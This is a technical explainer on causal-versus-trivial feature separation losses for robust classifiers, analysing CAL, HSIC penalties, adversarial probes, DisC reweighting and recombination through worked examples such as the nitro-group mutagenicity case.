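# Separating causal from trivial features with loss terms: what it does and does not do for robustness

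## Causal features, trivial features and why models learn shortcuts

A model trained on labelled examples will use any property of the input that helps it predict the label, including properties that only happen to accompany the label in the training data. Some training objectives try to reduce reliance on these properties by splitting the model's internal representation of an input into two parts, one for features that determine the label, called causal features, and one for features that only accompany it, called trivial features.

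Much of this work deals with graphs, and its usual example is a molecule. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts from a molecule's structure whether the molecule is mutagenic (causes mutations in DNA). In the paper's account, the nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) makes a molecule mutagenic and carbon rings are irrelevant, but most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data contain carbon rings. A model can therefore score well by using rings to make its predictions, but it will then wrongly classify non-mutagenic molecules as mutagenic in test data where most of them have rings too. The paper's remedy, Causal Attention Learning, popularized the paired terms "causal" and "trivial".

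### What ordinary training rewards

A neural network first turns its input into a representation, a vector of numbers. For a molecule, the network computes a vector for each atom, pools these into one vector for the whole molecule, and passes that to a classifier, which outputs a probability for each class. Information about nitro groups and rings is mixed together in the molecule's vector, not stored in separate entries.

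Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network until the average prediction error on the training examples is as low as possible. A regulariser is a further term that the designer adds in order to favour some property besides low error:

total loss = average prediction error + λ × regulariser

The terms that push causal and trivial features apart are regularisers, which are extra terms in the loss. The loss weight λ sets how strongly such a term counts.

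Whether a trained model appears to have learned the right features depends on the data used to test it. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data in which the relation between trivial features and the label has changed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the first kind of test and fails on the second. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classified new images of this kind easily but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would have passed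 the first test equally well, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller, so in-distribution accuracy cannot distinguish the three rules.

An environment is a source or condition of data collection within which the trivial features have a fixed relation to the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in the other, 90% do. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which is a sign that a model should not rely on grass. The paper describes the goal of robust learning as low error in the worst possible environment, even if that environment is absent from the training data.

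### Why the shortcut wins

Suppose a label has two equally common values, and each example has two features that can agree or disagree with the label. The trivial feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The causal feature agrees with it in 80% of examples in both sets. For the third row below, suppose also that the two features disagree with the label independently of each other.

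| The model predicts from | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the trivial feature alone | 90% | 10% |
| the causal feature alone | 80% | 80% |
| both, weighted to minimise training error | 90% | 10% |

Nothing in ordinary training favours the second row, even when the model has access to both features. The features conflict in 26% of the training examples. The trivial feature is right in most of these conflicts (18% of all training examples), so a model that minimises training error follows it every time. In the test data, following the trivial feature gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

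Arjovsky and colleagues created nearly this situation with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and flipped a quarter of the resulting labels at random, so digit shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green, so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. Their method adds a regulariser that penalises a representation when the best classifier on top of it differs between the two training environments. This made the network much more robust, raising test accuracy to 66.9%, but it lowered training accuracy to 70.8%.

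Other papers use the same arithmetic in more abstract form. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, each of which agrees with the label at a set rate. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) applies this to graphs made of two pieces. In one of its examples, the first piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time in both training environments, while the second disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

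A model can favour a shortcut over a more accurate predictor because the shortcut is simpler. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps on batches of examples. The label was the exclusive-or of two input bits, which therefore predicted it perfectly. A third bit, a simpler function than the exclusive-or, agreed with the label in most examples. They proved that the network learns the third bit first, exponentially fast, and that its growth then holds back the learning of the exclusive-or. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% on the rest. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, which is an extreme case.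 But in a simulation where 10% of examples disagreed, the third bit still dominated and the exclusive-or stayed weak.

Two statistical concepts, mutual information and independence, recur in the design of separation losses. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The trivial feature in the table carries 0.53 bits about the label, out of the one bit that a balanced two-way label contains. It carries the same amount in the test data, because a feature that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided you know which it is. Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the odds on the other. The two features in the table are not independent, since they agree in 74% of training examples.

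*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Under this definition, the trivial feature in the table would not count as a shortcut, because it still carries information about the label in the test data, although the correlation is reversed. For separation losses, it is more convenient to define a shortcut loosely, as a trivial feature that happens to predict the label in the training data.

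### Observing and intervening

An observation records the values that variables take when nobody interferes, while an intervention changes the process that produces the data so that a variable no longer follows its usual causes. For example, a chemist might survey existing molecules and observe that those with rings are more often mutagenic. To intervene, the chemist would change one group of atoms in a molecule and test it again.

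Chemists have come close to doing this for the nitro group. *Effects of the nitro-group on the mutagenicity and toxicity of some benzamines* reports tests of pairs of related compounds on strains of *Salmonella* bacteria. Aniline, a carbon ring with an amino group, was not mutagenic to any strain. p-Nitroaniline, the same molecule with a nitro group added, was directly mutagenic to the strain TA98, but not to a mutant of TA98 deficient in nitroreductase, an enzyme that acts on nitro groups. Since both compounds contain the ring, the nitro group accounts for the difference in mutagenicity.

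However, the rings in this example are not entirely trivial. *Structural features of nitroaromatics that determine mutagenic activity in Salmonella typhimurium* reports tests of 17 related nitro compounds in which mutagenic activity rose with molecular size as chemists added rings to nitrobenzene. According to *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026), a ring supports the activity of the nitro and amine groups attached to it but is not a warning sign by itself. In Mutag, a dataset of 4,337 molecules often used for this task, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) identifies a benzene ring together with a nitro group as the only motif that separates the classes. A loss term that removed all information about rings from the causal part would therefore discard some chemically relevant information, so the molecule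 with a causal nitro group and a trivial ring is best treated as a simplified example.

A small system of equations from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what observation misses. Let X₁ be a random number. Let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ²X₂ / (σ² + 1)

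With σ² = 10, the weights are about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect. These weights are correct for the observed data because X₂ is a close copy of Y. If we intervene and hold X₂ at zero, Y does not change, but the prediction becomes 0.09 × X₁. A model with a weight of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂ would have predicted less well before the intervention, but the intervention would not affect it.

### Two senses of "causal"

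Researchers use "causal" in two senses. In the strict sense, a causal feature is a cause of the label, so intervening to change the feature changes the label. In the looser sense, it is any feature that keeps the same relation to the label when the environment changes.

A feature can have a stable relation to the label without causing it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. Altering the tide would not alter the brightness, but the relation is stable, so a model that predicted one from the other might do fairly well. The graphs of Chen and colleagues are a clearer case. The procedure draws the label first and then picks both pieces of the graph to match it at set rates, so neither piece causes the label, and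 even the piece that a model ought to use has only a stable relation to it. With handwritten digits, whether the pixels cause the label depends on where the label comes from, because an annotator chooses a label in response to the pixels, while the digit that a writer had in mind causes them.

Few authors say which sense they mean. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or caused harm.

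A loss term is calculated from recorded inputs and labels and does not change the process that produced them, so it cannot by itself establish that a feature is causal in the strict sense. It can address the looser sense if the records come from several environments that differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the common practice of shuffling all examples together destroys the information about environments, and Chen and colleagues add that this information is often expensive to obtain for graphs. Without it, the designer has to assume something about what trivial features are like. The two senses coincide in one case. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is stable under every intervention that leaves the label's own mechanism intact if, and only if, it uses only the direct causes of the label. No dataset covers all of those interventions, because they include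 hypothetical ones.

### From separation to reliance

Separation losses raise the question of whether storing causal and trivial features separately makes a model rely on the causal ones. Trained networks do not usually keep the two neatly apart. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning in vision models was spread over the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forgetting the core one. If graph networks behave similarly, the final representation may contain little causal information for a loss term to separate.

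A network can also store features separately without any special loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when the share of disagreeing examples stays fixed, their network eventually learns the exclusive-or as well as the shortcut, and its neurons fall into two disjoint groups, one for each feature. But the network retains the shortcut, and its output is an average over all its neurons, including those that encode the shortcut.

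Even if a representation holds the causal feature in one half and the trivial feature in the other, with no leakage, a classifier that reads both halves and minimises training error still gets the result in the third row of the 90/80 table, 10% accuracy on the test data. It reaches 80% only if something makes it predict from the half meant to be causal alone, and only if that half holds the causal feature. Minimising training error favours putting the trivial feature in that half instead, because the trivial feature gives 90% training accuracy and the causal feature gives 80%.

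## How a loss term splits a representation into two parts

Causal Attention Learning (CAL) makes two weighted copies of each graph, one meant to hold the causal features and the other the trivial features. It trains the two copies towards opposite targets. Several later graph methods keep this layout and replace one or two of the loss terms, so CAL is a useful baseline for comparing them.

### Two weighted copies of one graph

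CAL receives a graph as two matrices. X lists the features of every node, and A records which nodes are connected. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. The encoder, an ordinary graph neural network, computes a vector h_i for each node i from the features of that node and its neighbours.

A small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then turns each node's vector into two attention scores:

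(α_c, α_t) = softmax(MLP(h_i))

The softmax function makes the two scores positive and makes them sum to one, so α_c is the share of the node that goes to the causal copy and α_t is the share that goes to the trivial copy. A second small network does the same for each edge, using the vectors of the two nodes that the edge joins. Sui and colleagues collect the causal scores of the nodes in a mask M_x and those of the edges in a mask M_a, and multiply entry by entry (⊙):

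causal graph = (A ⊙ M_a, X ⊙ M_x)

trivial graph = (A ⊙ (1 − M_a), X ⊙ (1 − M_x))

If the nitrogen atom of a nitro group gets a causal score of 0.9, its features enter the causal graph at 90% strength and the trivial graph at 10%. Nobody labels the atoms as causal or trivial, so the scores depend entirely on the loss.

Each copy passes through its own graph layer. A readout function then pools each copy's node vectors into one vector, h_c for the causal graph and h_t for the trivial graph. Separate classifiers turn these vectors into class probabilities, z_c and z_t. At test time, CAL uses only the causal graph to make its prediction.

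The masks alone guarantee very little separation between the two copies. A softmax score is never exactly 0 or 1, so every atom is present in both copies at some strength. A later layer with large weights can amplify an atom that the mask has scaled down. If all the scores are 0.5, the two copies are identical.

### The CAL objective

CAL minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_sup + λ1 L_unif + λ2 L_caus

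L_sup is the cross-entropy of the causal branch: the negative logarithm of the probability that its classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over the training graphs. L_unif is the uniform loss on the trivial branch. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution u and the branch's prediction. For K classes,

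KL(u ‖ z_t) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln z_t

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has a loss of 0 and a 90/10 prediction has a loss of 0.51. The loss grows without limit as the branch becomes certain. L_caus is the recombination term, a cross-entropy computed after adding the causal vector of one graph to the trivial vector of another.

L_sup and L_unif separate the representation into two parts. Sui and colleagues accordingly describe λ1 as the strength of disentanglement and λ2 as the strength of the intervention. Both loss terms act on the same masks, and because a node's scores sum to one, strengthening it in one copy weakens it in the other. When a node helps to predict the label, raising its causal score lowers L_sup. It also lowers L_unif, because the trivial branch has less to predict from. Both terms therefore push predictive nodes into the causal graph.

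Sui and colleagues justify the uniform target by describing trivial patterns as unnecessary for classification, but a pattern can be unnecessary and still predict the label. In their synthetic data, the label is the shape (house, cycle, grid or diamond) attached to a larger background graph, so the shape is enough to determine it. In the biased versions of the data, the background also predicts the label. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the houses are attached to a tree, compared with 10% of each other shape. The four classes are equally common, so a graph with a tree is a house with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 75%. A trivial branch that held only the tree could therefore make a fairly confident prediction, and the uniform loss, L_unif, would penalise it for doing so. The designer wants the tree in the trivial graph, but L_unif rewards moving it to the causal graph. Any pressure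 to keep it in the trivial graph would have to come from L_caus.

### How CAL can meet its targets without separating anything

The two separating terms have solutions that leave causal and trivial features mixed. In one, the trivial branch's classifier ignores its input. CAL's published algorithm updates all trainable parameters, including this classifier's, to minimise the total loss. If the weights and biases of the classifier's last layer are zero, it gives every class the same probability for every graph, and L_unif is zero. The vector h_t may then encode the rings, the nitro group or the whole molecule. L_unif also sends no gradient back to the masks, so it no longer affects how they split the features.

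This is an inference from the equations, not a result that Sui and colleagues report. The loss permits this outcome, but training may not reach it. Before the classifier becomes flat, L_unif sends gradients to the masks and may move some features. The inference also depends on the algorithm as printed. An implementation could train the trivial classifier to predict the label and use the uniform target only to update the masks and the encoder. A flat classifier would then no longer be a solution.

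Another solution is to leave the trivial graph almost empty. If all the causal scores are close to 1, the causal graph is nearly the full graph and L_sup is nearly the loss of ordinary training. The trivial graph then contains almost nothing, so its branch can easily make uniform predictions. Sui and colleagues argue that this will not happen because, according to earlier work, the causal part has more mutual information with the label than the full graph does. This cannot be literally true of a part that the network computes from the graph, because no function of the graph can carry more information about the label than the graph itself. A weaker version of the argument may hold, because a smaller graph with less noise can be easier to learn from when data are limited. But it does not rule out an empty trivial graph when the trivial features add information that the causal features lack,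 as the rings do when they agree with the label in 90% of training molecules and the nitro group agrees in 80%.

Sui and colleagues also show attention maps in which the high causal scores fall almost entirely on the shapes that determine the label or, in graphs made from images of handwritten digits, on the digits themselves. These maps are evidence against a complete collapse in those experiments. However, they come from the full method, so they do not show that L_sup and L_unif would produce the same scores without recombination.

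A variant called ECAL changes two details of this mechanism. In it, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Causal Signals from Edges for Label Imbalance in Graph Classification*, compute the attention scores from edge features as well as node features, so that the type of a chemical bond, for example, can influence the split. They also reverse the KL divergence:

KL(z_t ‖ u) = ln K − H(z_t)

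where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. This version cannot exceed ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes, and its pull weakens when the branch is very sure of itself. For a 99% prediction, the gradient on the winning class's score is about 0.05, compared with 0.49 in CAL's version. Both versions are zero for a uniform prediction, so a classifier that ignores its input satisfies either.

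ECAL is designed for imbalanced labels, where the uniform target has another weakness. If 90% of molecules are non-toxic, the best prediction without any information about a molecule is 90/10. A 50/50 prediction therefore shows only that the classifier has learned to produce that output, not that the branch lacks information.

### Dependence penalties

A dependence penalty places no requirement on the prediction of either part. It measures some relation D between the two parts and adds it to the prediction error:

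L = L_sup + λ D(h_c, h_t)

The simplest choice is orthogonality, which penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

D = (h_c · h_t)² / (|h_c|² |h_t|²)

The penalty is zero when the vectors are orthogonal in every example, but orthogonal vectors can still contain the same information. For example, if a number s describes the molecule, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are always orthogonal, yet s can be recovered exactly from either one.

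The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) comes closer to testing independence. It compares two tables of similarities for a batch of m examples. The entry K_ij is the similarity between the causal parts of examples i and j, and L_ij is the similarity between their trivial parts. The usual estimate is

HSIC = tr(K R L R) / (m − 1)²

where R subtracts the averages from a table and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. HSIC is large when examples with similar causal parts also tend to have similar trivial parts. With a suitable similarity function, such as the radial basis function, which decays with the squared distance between two vectors, the HSIC of the underlying distribution is zero only if the parts are independent. An estimate from one batch is noisier.

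Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification*, use this criterion in a method called CIE, which labels single nodes in a graph instead of whole graphs. They criticise CAL for ignoring the relation between the two parts, and replace its uniform loss with a normalised HSIC:

D = HSIC(H_c, H_s) / √(HSIC(H_c, H_c) × HSIC(H_s, H_s))

H_c and H_s are the causal and trivial parts of the node vectors. The penalty uses normalised HSIC because plain HSIC depends on the scale of the vectors, so a network could lower the penalty just by shrinking one part.

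CIE's mask makes it hard for the causal and trivial parts to be independent. It gives each node one causal score m and splits the node's vector h into m × h and (1 − m) × h. Both parts point in the same direction, so both carry any information in that direction unless one is practically zero. *Optimizing Graph Causal Classification Models* (Job, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a gate with a separate score for each entry of the vector. Its method, CCAGNN, can send one entry to the causal part and the next to the trivial part, so the two parts can satisfy its orthogonality constraint.

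CCAGNN also penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the parts:

D = E[T(h_c, h_t)] − ln E[exp T(h_c′, h_t)]

T is a function that scores how well two vectors match. The first average is over true pairs from the same example, while the second uses causal vectors h_c′ from a queue of other examples. For any T, the exact value of this expression is at most the true mutual information, and the best possible T makes them equal. A small value therefore indicates that the parts share little information only if T is continually trained to detect dependence. If T gives every pair the same score, the expression is zero however much information the parts share. If T and the encoders both minimise it, the value can even become negative because true pairs get lower scores than mismatched ones, and that systematic difference means the parts are still dependent.

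CAL makes its final prediction from the causal part alone, but CCAGNN adds the two parts together with learned weights and predicts from the sum. This difference matters for robustness because a confidence signal trains the weights to favour whichever part predicts more reliably. If the shortcut is the better predictor in the training data, the signal favours the shortcut, even when the two parts are perfectly separated.

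A constant trivial part minimises every penalty that measures plain dependence, because a constant is independent of everything. The causal part can then hold the full graph, as in ordinary training. Normalisation makes this case undefined, because it divides zero by zero, but it does not reward the intended split either. In the 90/80 example, the nitro group and the rings agree in 74% of training molecules, so their correlation is 0.48 if each feature is coded as +1 or −1. If the split is exactly as the designer intended, HSIC with a plain product as its similarity function equals the squared correlation, 0.23.

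CIE assumes that causal and spurious features are independent. However, its causal diagram has an arrow from the spurious features to the causal ones, which would normally make them dependent in the observed data. A loss term that penalizes dependence therefore penalizes the same correlation that makes a shortcut useful for prediction.

The penalty can even reach zero with the features in the wrong parts. This happens if the causal part holds the rings and the trivial part records only whether the rings and the nitro group agree. Because the example is symmetric, the chance of agreement is the same whether or not the molecule has rings, so the two parts are independent. L_sup is also lower for this arrangement than for the intended one, because the rings are the better predictor in training.

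### Adversarial removal

A flat classifier satisfies CAL's uniform loss because nothing trains that classifier to find the label. Adversarial removal adds this training. A probe, which is a separate classifier D, tries to predict the label y from the trivial part, while the encoder and masks try to make it fail:

the probe minimises CE(D(h_t), y)

the encoder minimises L_sup − λ CE(D(h_t), y)

If the probe is as good as possible, its average cross-entropy (CE) equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once h_t is known. This uncertainty is largest when h_t contains no information about the label, so the encoder does best by removing all of that information. Training can be unstable because the encoder may also raise the probe's loss by making it confidently wrong. h_t then still contains the information, and the probe recovers once it learns to reverse its predictions.

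No probe can predict the label from an empty trivial part, so leaving h_t empty is one false solution. A weak probe allows another, in which h_t still contains the label information in a form the probe can't detect. If the label is the exclusive-or of two entries of h_t, a linear probe does no better than chance, but a slightly larger network can predict the label perfectly. Even an ideal probe has the same problem with shortcuts as the uniform loss, because it forces any ring that predicts the label out of the trivial part.

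The probe can instead be trained to predict the environment from the causal part, which better matches the looser sense of "causal". Whether this test catches a shortcut depends on the probe's inputs. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so the probe cannot predict the environment from a causal part that contains only colour, and the shortcut passes the test. If the probe also receives the true label, it can use how often colour and label agree, which differs between the two environments, so colour now helps predict the environment. Digit shape does not, because it agrees with the label equally often in both. Both versions of the probe require records of the environment. A constant causal part would also prevent the probe from predicting the environment, but L_sup penalises it because it is useless for predicting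 the label.

Some adversarial methods for images require a different kind of prior knowledge. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work that trains a network adversarially against a second one built to pick up colour and texture. They object that someone must first identify the type of bias, which takes expensive labour, and that the network remains exposed to other types.

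### A branch that learns the shortcut first

Lee and colleagues do not need to specify the bias because they assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than causal features. They train two image encoders together. One is deliberately biased, and the other learns from the examples the first gets wrong, where the shortcut fails. *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to graphs in a method called DisC.

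The biased branch minimises the generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the branch gives the correct class, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches ordinary cross-entropy. The formula's gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy, which shifts weight from examples the branch predicts poorly to those it already predicts well.

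The effect is large in the 90/80 example. A branch that sees only the rings and minimises ordinary cross-entropy gives 90% probability to the class they suggest, which matches their reliability. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 is lowest when the branch gives that class 99.9%. It also weakens the incentive to learn anything else. If the branch has learned the rings and then gains access to the nitro group, it can reduce its ordinary cross-entropy by 22%, but its generalised cross-entropy by only 3%.

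The causal branch uses ordinary cross-entropy with a weight W on each example:

W = CE_b / (CE_c + CE_b)

CE_b and CE_c are the ordinary cross-entropies of the biased and causal branches on that example. The weight is close to 1 when the biased branch fails badly and close to 0 when it succeeds easily. Lee and colleagues minimise

L_dis = W × CE_c + λ_dis × GCE_b

and DisC uses the same sum without λ_dis. In both methods, the loss of one branch does not update the encoder of the other.

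Fan and colleagues support the assumption about easy shortcuts with graphs made from handwritten digits. They give each digit a preferred background colour and vary the share of training images that follow this rule from 80% to 95%. Only the digit's shape determines the label perfectly, but ordinary graph networks relied mostly on the background when the bias was severe. Their accuracy on test images with the same bias was close to the share of images that followed the rule, and it dropped sharply on test images without the bias. This evidence covers only coloured backgrounds, so it cannot show that the shortcuts in other data are equally simple.

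DisC computes a causal score for every edge and gives the biased branch the remainder, but both branches receive all the node features. In the digit graphs, these features include the average colour of each image patch. Masking the edges around the background does not remove its colour from the causal branch, because a network that pools over all the nodes can still read it. Lee and colleagues instead give each encoder the whole image, and any difference between the two encoders comes from the losses.

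In both methods, the causal classifier receives the causal and biased vectors joined end to end. Blocking the gradients stops its loss from changing the biased encoder, but the classifier can still put weight on the biased vector, which holds the shortcut in a form that is easy to use. Fan and colleagues say that the blocked gradients ensure that each classifier relies mainly on its own vector, but nothing in the equations enforces this.

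Reweighting is limited when few examples contradict the shortcut. Lee and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where each of the ten digits usually had its own colour. They trained one network on a set in which 5% of the images broke the colour rule, but these made up only 1% of each batch. For a second network, only 1% of the available images broke the rule, but they were repeated until they made up half of each batch. The first network, which saw more varied exceptions, reached 78.0% accuracy on unbiased test images, and the second reached 67.2%. The same comparison on small photographs with artificial textures gave 36.7% and 33.1%. Giving a rare example more weight does not supply new examples of what a digit can look like. Lee and colleagues use this result to motivate recombination.

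The weights can also produce a false solution when there are only two classes. Suppose the biased branch predicts the class from the rings with 99.9% confidence, while the causal branch still outputs 50/50. The weight formula then gives 99% of the total weight to the 10% of molecules in which the rings suggest the wrong class. The causal branch can lower its loss by predicting the opposite of what the rings suggest, which is correct for all of these molecules, while the nitro group predicts the label correctly for only 80% of them. The formula does not correct this mistake, because when the causal branch does badly on the other molecules, CE_c rises and their weight falls further. With ten classes the danger is smaller, since knowing that the background suggests the wrong digit still leaves nine possibilities.

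### Opposite targets for the trivial branch

CAL trains its trivial branch to be uninformative about the label, whereas DisC and Lee and colleagues train theirs to predict it. The choice depends on what kind of trivial features the designer expects. CAL's approach suits features that are irrelevant to the label even in the training data, such as random background structure, while training the branch to predict the label suits shortcuts that are easy to learn.

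The table illustrates the difference with the 90/80 example. It gives the lowest value that each loss on the trivial part can reach under two arrangements. In the intended arrangement, the causal part holds the nitro group and the trivial part holds the rings. In the other, the causal part holds everything.

| Loss or measure on the trivial part | Intended split | Empty trivial part |
|---|---|---|
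| Uniform loss, trivial classifier trained as in CAL | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform loss, trivial classifier trained to predict the label | 0.51 | 0 |
| HSIC with a plain product as similarity | 0.23 | 0 |
| Information about the label that an ideal probe can read | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

CAL's uniform loss does not distinguish between the intended split and one with an empty trivial part. HSIC, the adversarial probe and a stricter uniform loss all favour the empty trivial part. Of the losses in the table, only generalised cross-entropy favours the intended split, because it rewards the trivial branch for holding a predictive feature.

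That advantage disappears if the easiest predictive feature is the causal one. If the rings had no relation to the label in the training data, the biased branch would learn the nitro group, reaching a generalised cross-entropy of 0.28. The largest weights would then go to the 20% of molecules in which the nitro group predicts the wrong label, so the causal branch would train mostly on exceptions to the causal rule.

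## How recombining the parts imitates an intervention

Recombination joins the causal part of one example to the trivial part of another, so that the two parts no longer vary together. This changes the examples a classifier learns from, whereas separation losses affect where a model stores a feature. Sui and colleagues justify recombination with the backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference that predicts the result of an intervention from observations alone.

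### The backdoor adjustment in three steps

Let C be the causal feature, S the trivial feature and Y the label. P(Y | C) is the distribution of labels among examples that happen to have a given value of C. P(Y | do(C)) is the distribution of labels that would result if someone set C to that value in every example. The two can differ when S is a confounder, which influences both C and Y, because examples with different values of C then tend to differ in S too.

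Setting C by hand cuts the influence of S on C. Let P_m stand for probabilities after this change. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula as follows, with each sum running over the values s of the trivial feature:

Step 1: P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P_m(Y | C, s) P_m(s | C)

Step 2: P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P_m(Y | C, s) P_m(s)

Step 3: P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

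Step 1 divides the examples by their value of S and adds up the pieces. This is the law of total probability, which involves no causal assumption.

Step 2 replaces P_m(s | C) with P_m(s), because setting C by hand makes S and C independent. This assumes that C does not influence S, either directly or through the label.

Step 3 replaces the probabilities after the intervention with those before it, which can be estimated from the observed data. This assumes that the intervention does not change S, and that the label Y depends on C and S in the same way whether C arose naturally or someone set it. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both C and Y. In practice, the data must also contain every combination of C and S, because P(Y | C, s) cannot be estimated for combinations that are missing.

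Pearl and colleagues illustrate the formula with 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women, some of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Weighting these rates by the shares of men and women gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does. Pooling the data makes the drug look harmful when it isn't, because gender influenced both who took it and who recovered.

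The same calculation can mislead if the causal story is wrong. In the 90/80 example, 97% of the molecules with both a nitro group and rings are mutagenic, compared with 31% of those with a nitro group and no rings. Half of all molecules have rings, so the formula gives a 64% chance of mutagenicity for a molecule that someone has given a nitro group. That is correct if rings are a confounder. But the data would look identical if the nitro group influenced mutagenicity and mutagenicity then influenced the presence of rings, for instance because of how someone chose the molecules. The correct answer would then be 80%, and adjusting for rings would distort it. The backdoor criterion, the usual test of what to adjust for, prevents this mistake by excluding any variable that C influences.

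### What CAL does in place of the sum

In the causal diagram of Sui and colleagues, the graph gives rise to both C and S, and both feed into the model's representation. The representation produces Y, the model's prediction rather than the recorded label. S creates a second route from C to Y, which runs from C back to the graph, then through S and the representation. C does not influence S in this diagram, so adjusting for S is legitimate.

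The sum is still hard to compute, because nobody has recorded which features of each graph are causal and which are trivial. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes how methods of this type get round the problem by treating C as information that the model decodes from the input, rather than as a hidden factor that generated the input. The intervention is then on something the model has computed, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the decoding. Chen and colleagues add that the spurious part in CIE, the node-labelling method, takes continuous values, so a sum over them can only be approximate.

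The problem is simpler when the confounder has been recorded. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) describes a method that adjusts each feature from the last hidden layer of a trained image network to reduce the confounder's influence, then trains a new classifier on the adjusted features. The method requires the confounder's value for every training and test image.

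CAL has no such records, so it uses the trivial vectors that its own masks produce. For each graph, it adds the causal vector h_c to the trivial vector h_t′ of another graph and passes the sum to a classifier Φ:

z′ = Φ(h_c + h_t′)

L_caus = average of −ln z′[y]

Here z′[y] is the probability that Φ assigns to y, the label of the graph that supplied the causal vector. The average is defined over every pairing of a causal vector with a trivial vector from the training data, but CAL only shuffles the trivial vectors within each batch, so each graph gets one random partner per pass through the data. In the synthetic experiments, which use 100 passes, each graph is paired with at most 100 of the 5,600 training graphs.

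L_caus resembles the adjustment formula but does not estimate it. The formula uses the labels of observed combinations, while L_caus creates new combinations and gives them assumed labels. In the 90/80 example, 31% of the observed molecules with a nitro group and no rings are mutagenic, but 80% of the recombined examples with these features are labeled mutagenic, because each keeps the label of the molecule that supplied its nitro group. Training on recombined examples therefore leads to a prediction of 80%, whereas the formula gives 64%. The designer wants 80% if the recombined feature has no effect on the label, but if it is a confounder, which does affect the label, the assumed labels would be wrong.

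### Why shuffling can make a shortcut useless

Suppose the split is right, so that the nitro group is in the causal part and the rings are in the trivial part. Before shuffling, the rings agree with the label in 90% of molecules. After shuffling, a molecule's rings come from a partner that has the same label half the time. The rings then agree with the molecule's own label in

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

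of cases, which is no better than guessing. The nitro group still agrees in 80%. A classifier trained only on these recombined examples gains nothing from the trivial part, so minimising training error now leads it to follow the nitro group, and it keeps its 80% accuracy when the rings reverse in the test data. With unequal classes, the agreement after shuffling would not be exactly 50%, but the rings would still carry no information about the label.

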